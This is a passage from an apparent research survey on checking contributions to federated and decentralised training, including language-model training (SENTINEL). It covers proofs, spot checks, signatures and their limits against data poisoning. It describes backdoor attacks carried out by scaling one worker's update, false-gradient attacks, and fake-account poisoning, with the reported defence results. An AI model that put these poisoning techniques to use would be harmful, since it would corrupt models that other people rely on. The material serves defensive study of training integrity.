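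Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that forcing exactly repeatable results added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model. Their proposal combines early commitments, recordings of network traffic and proofs of sampled steps. They estimate a total overhead of about 2% to 10% for the trainer at 405 billion parameters, but expect a working prototype to take about three years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes sampling from records committed in advance. Its main plan is to recompute the samples in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

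### Limits on encrypted updates

Some federated systems encrypt the workers' updates so that the server learns only their sum. This protects privacy but also hides outliers. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each worker therefore proves that its encrypted update is within a set limit, either on its total length or on its largest entry. The proof does not show where the update came from, so a worker can still send a made-up vector that respects the limit.

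Without a limit on the length of updates, Lycklama and colleagues could plant a backdoor by controlling one worker for one round and scaling up its update by a factor of 30 or 100. A limit stopped this attack. It also stopped a malicious worker that took part in every round from making the model misread ordinary 7s as 1s. It was much less effective against attacks on rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style, because few honest workers hold examples that would correct the model.

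*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the communication this takes to three rounds per update, and can finish the sum even when some workers cheat. On one thread of an Apple M4 chip, a worker needed about one second to produce its proofs for roughly 1,000 values and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. If the time kept growing in proportion, proofs for the 1.6-million-parameter network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked would take about 25 minutes per round. Ma and colleagues treat large language models as out of scope.

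Workers may also distrust the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has the server prove that it excluded outliers and combined the remaining updates correctly. It filters updates by the angle between them because Krum and the median require sorting and other operations that take a lot of computation to prove. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale tested. The system doesn't verify how workers produced their updates, so corrupted workers can still send arbitrary vectors.

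### Language models trained by strangers' machines

Some projects train language models by pooling computers whose owners don't know or trust one another. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Pluralis Research that checks contributions statistically instead of requiring proofs. They rejected full duplication because it would use half the available computing power, and random spot checks because some attacks can damage training within a few steps.

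The model's layers are divided among the workers. One worker passes its layers' outputs to the next, and gradients travel back the same way, so the server has no set of comparable gradients to filter at each handover. Instead, trusted machines between the stages keep a running average of what normally passes through. They flag a worker whose output deviates from this average by more than a set threshold, and ban it after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is more than a hundred times the threshold. A worker with fewer than five violations can lower its count through a long enough run of clean steps, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional anomaly.

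Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers. In more than 75 attack set-ups, the system caught harmful attacks more often than weak ones. The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, workers that escape detection have little effect on whether training converges.

Like robust aggregation, these checks limit how unusual a contribution can look but don't establish that the worker computed it correctly. The system also requires all workers to be honest during a start-up period and a majority to be honest at every stage. Honest machines handle the first and last layers, which process the data and compute the loss, so the untrusted workers provide only computing power and can't poison the data.

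### How much verification helps

Under the conditions of the 2022 theorem, verification does not change which targets an attacker can reach, because a poisoner can get as close to them as needed while computing every gradient honestly. In the earlier one-parameter example, a proof would certify every report computed from the single poisoned data point.

Range checks and fixed datasets can still make the attack harder. An input limit would reject any poisoned data point outside it, and requiring valid pixel values greatly increased the number of images needed in the attack on handwritten digits. An attacker who must fix its data before training can't use the server's broadcasts to work out the honest users' contributions. It might learn them from an earlier run, but a wrong guess would make the attack miss its target. Commitments also preserve evidence, because an investigator can later ask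 a suspect to reveal the data behind a fingerprint.

Verification helps more where the theorem's conditions fail. If a worker has to compute true gradients on fixed data, it can't keep the model swinging indefinitely by alternating between huge false gradients. For neural networks, the benefit may be large. In Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, false gradients usually did far more damage than poisoned images, even though the attacker made new poisoned images at every step. Requiring workers to commit to their data in advance would prevent that.

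The 2024 bounds on optimisation error give less reason to verify. The poisoners in the lower bound compute true gradients on fixed data, so they would pass both checks. A range check can't exclude their data without also excluding honest workers who hold the same unusual values. Verification can't improve the order of the worst-case error, though it might improve the constant. It also doesn't replace robust aggregation, because poisoned data can do unlimited harm to a plain average when inputs or numerical answers are unbounded.

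The 2026 result is more favourable to verification. Boudou and colleagues define a poisoner as a worker that follows the algorithm on data chosen before training, and verification can enforce exactly this restriction. It would therefore remove the extra generalisation error that false gradients can cause.

A cap on the length of each report would provide much of that improvement with less computation. In the earlier example with 15 workers, every number between −1 and 1 is a genuine gradient, so a proof that the gradient came from some data would do no better than the cap unless the worker also had to commit to its data. The gap may also be no more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt. A thousandfold increase in computation is hard to justify on these grounds alone, and a server that can set a sensible cap should probably try that first.

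### Signed data and known contributors

Farhadkhani and colleagues write that safe learning arguably requires training only on cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. The contributor signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed them and that nobody has altered them since. An attacker therefore can't submit examples in another person's name or tamper with that person's examples on the way to the server. If a dataset lists the web addresses of images, a trainer could reject unsigned images that an attacker had placed at a lapsed address.

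Signatures don't stop one person from creating a separate key for each of a thousand fake accounts. Identity checks make this harder, and they let a system limit each person's influence and keep out people it has expelled. But they take away anonymity, and without it people may be less willing to contribute honest data about sensitive subjects such as their health.

An authenticated contributor can still poison the data, because a signature establishes only who supplied an example, not whether it is truthful. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that real users often care about what a system recommends to other people. Activists, companies and politicians have reasons to promote particular views or products under their own names. The 2022 theorem already assumes that every user's dataset is signed, so its poisoner is an authenticated user.

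Signing data at the source has a similar weakness. A camera with a key locked inside its chip can prove that a photograph came from its sensor, but its owner can still photograph a doctored picture on a screen or mislabel a genuine scene.
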